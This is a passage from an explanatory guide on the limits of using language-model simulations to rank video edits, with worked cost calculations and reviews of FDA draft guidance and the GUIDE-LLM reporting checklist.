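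Hullman and colleagues also cite a large replication project in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from published studies. The models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. Suppose one model had both rates and 10 of 100 ideas work. The model would flag about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. Fewer than 10% of the flagged ideas would work, which is no better than picking at random. A model can therefore reproduce most known findings and still be useless for screening. This example is close to a worst case, since both rates are the highest among several models and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect could also work better than flagging the significant ones.

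Numbering five edits from first to last puts all ten pairs in order. The department's tiers order only eight, because A and B are tied, as are C and D. Placebo edits can show that a gap is too small to trust, but not that a larger gap matters to viewers.

Hullman and colleagues say that researchers can find out how coarse the rankings are only by comparing them with human data in each field. They propose that labs routinely publish how they used simulations to choose what to study, along with the human results that followed. With enough of these reports, researchers could work out how large a simulated difference must be for human results to agree with it at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time, and treat smaller differences as ties.

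This is a good proposal, and it would require little extra from labs that already run both kinds of study. But labs may be more willing to publish a simulation that picked a winner than one that didn't, and a lab that tests only its top three ideas learns nothing about the ones it rejected. Posting the ranking before the human study begins would help with the first problem, and testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked ideas would help with the second.

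### Whether the caveats are worth the trouble

A campaign manager could reasonably object that these checks and warnings defeat the purpose of a quick screening tool. The scores took an hour to produce, and the checks could take a week. A busy director who sees a page of warnings may ignore the ranking and follow a hunch that has no warnings attached but may well be worse.

The complaint is fair when the warnings would be the same whichever edit ranked first. But some caveats change what the department should do, and the department can identify them by comparing the harm a wrong pick would do with the effort a test would take.

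Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the department is choosing between two edits, and that the better one would help 2 more viewers in a hundred remember the advice. The department values each additional viewer who remembers it at $1. Testing each edit on 4,000 people costs $8,000 in total and identifies the better one about 96% of the time.

If the video will reach 100,000 people, a wrong pick costs $2,000. The test costs more than that, so a one-line report is enough, and the department should use the higher-scoring edit without running the test, even if the score is no better than a coin toss.

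If the video will reach 2 million people, a wrong pick costs $40,000. If p is the chance that the higher-scoring edit is the wrong one, the expected loss without a test is $40,000 × p. With a test, it is $8,000 plus 4% of $40,000, or $9,600. The test is therefore worth running if p is above 0.24.

Without the line about grounding data, a director would see only "A came first" and treat three different situations alike. For A and C, the validation study suggests that p is about 0.10, so the department could skip the test, although the interval allows values up to 0.30. For A and B, p is about 0.40, so the department should test. If there is no validation study, the department has no good estimate of p and should probably test both comparisons.

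The caveats can be short. The sound report is only about 50 words longer than the other one, and its first sentence is the recommendation. The full list of caveats can go in an attachment.

The calculation covers only the cost of choosing the less helpful edit. If an edit could lead viewers to misunderstand medical advice, the wrong choice might cost far more than $40,000, so a test would be worthwhile even for a small audience.

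### Reporting standards and their status

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies much the same reasoning in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency asks drug companies to define the question and the model's "context of use", assess the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is good enough for that use. The context of use is the model's exact role, including whether other evidence will also inform the answer.

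Risk in this framework combines model influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong answer would be). In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both influence and consequence are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is. A mistake would be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium.

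A ranking signal resembles the second example. If the department uses the scores to choose which edits to test, the model has little influence because viewers' answers determine what gets published. The model has all the influence if the department publishes A because of its score. If the model isn't credible enough, the department has the same options as a company. It can add other evidence or safeguards, test the model more rigorously, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use.

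The guidance doesn't apply to the department's video, which isn't a drug. It also excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't cover a predictor that ranks newly designed proteins. It isn't binding and appears to still be a draft in December 2026. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting a final version. In July, the agency's drug centre updated its list of planned guidance. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the new AI item concerns software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made the pace of further work uncertain, though the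 acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority.

Readers looking for the final version may find "super intelligence" or "SI" where they expect "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) explains on its website that a recent executive order has federal agencies making this change, and that both terms are in use during the transition.

The agency and its European counterpart have also agreed on ten short principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), which are final but very general. The most relevant ones call for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to the risk, and a plain-language account of the model's performance and limitations.

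*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences, is the closest thing to a standard for research with language models. Version 1.1 has 14 required items, including the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the number of runs and the full prompts. Researchers who follow it also disclose whether they changed their prompts after seeing interim results, which would expose some of the selective reporting described above.

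The checklist's examples don't include ranking edits with simulated participants, and it has gaps for that use. Its "human validation" item covers whether people reviewed the model's output, not how people respond to the edits. Reporting whether the test material was in the model's training data is optional, and no item covers how many candidates the researchers scored. Researchers could therefore complete all 14 items and still present a ranking that nobody has compared with people's behaviour. For market researchers, NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* suggests a workflow for simulated respondents that includes validation steps. None of these documents deals specifically with brain-response models.

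### Questions to ask about someone else's report

- Did any people take part? Words like "tested", "viewers" and "respondents" can all describe a simulation.
- If people did take part, which versions did they see? Brain scans from an earlier study of other adverts are not evidence about these edits.
- What is each percentage a percentage of? If the answer is a score, the figure is not an effect on people.
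- Does the accuracy figure come from different inputs or from versions of the same input? Only the second kind is evidence that the model can choose between edits.
- How many edits, prompts and readouts did the team try before it settled on these?
- How far apart do placebo edits score? Without that number, nobody can tell whether first place and second place are really different.
- Could the writer have explained the opposite ranking just as easily? If B had won, a report might have praised its "calm pacing" with equal confidence.
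- Who paid for the scoring, and does the same company sell the edits or the model?
- Which result would make the writer withdraw the recommendation, and has anyone planned the measurement that could produce it?
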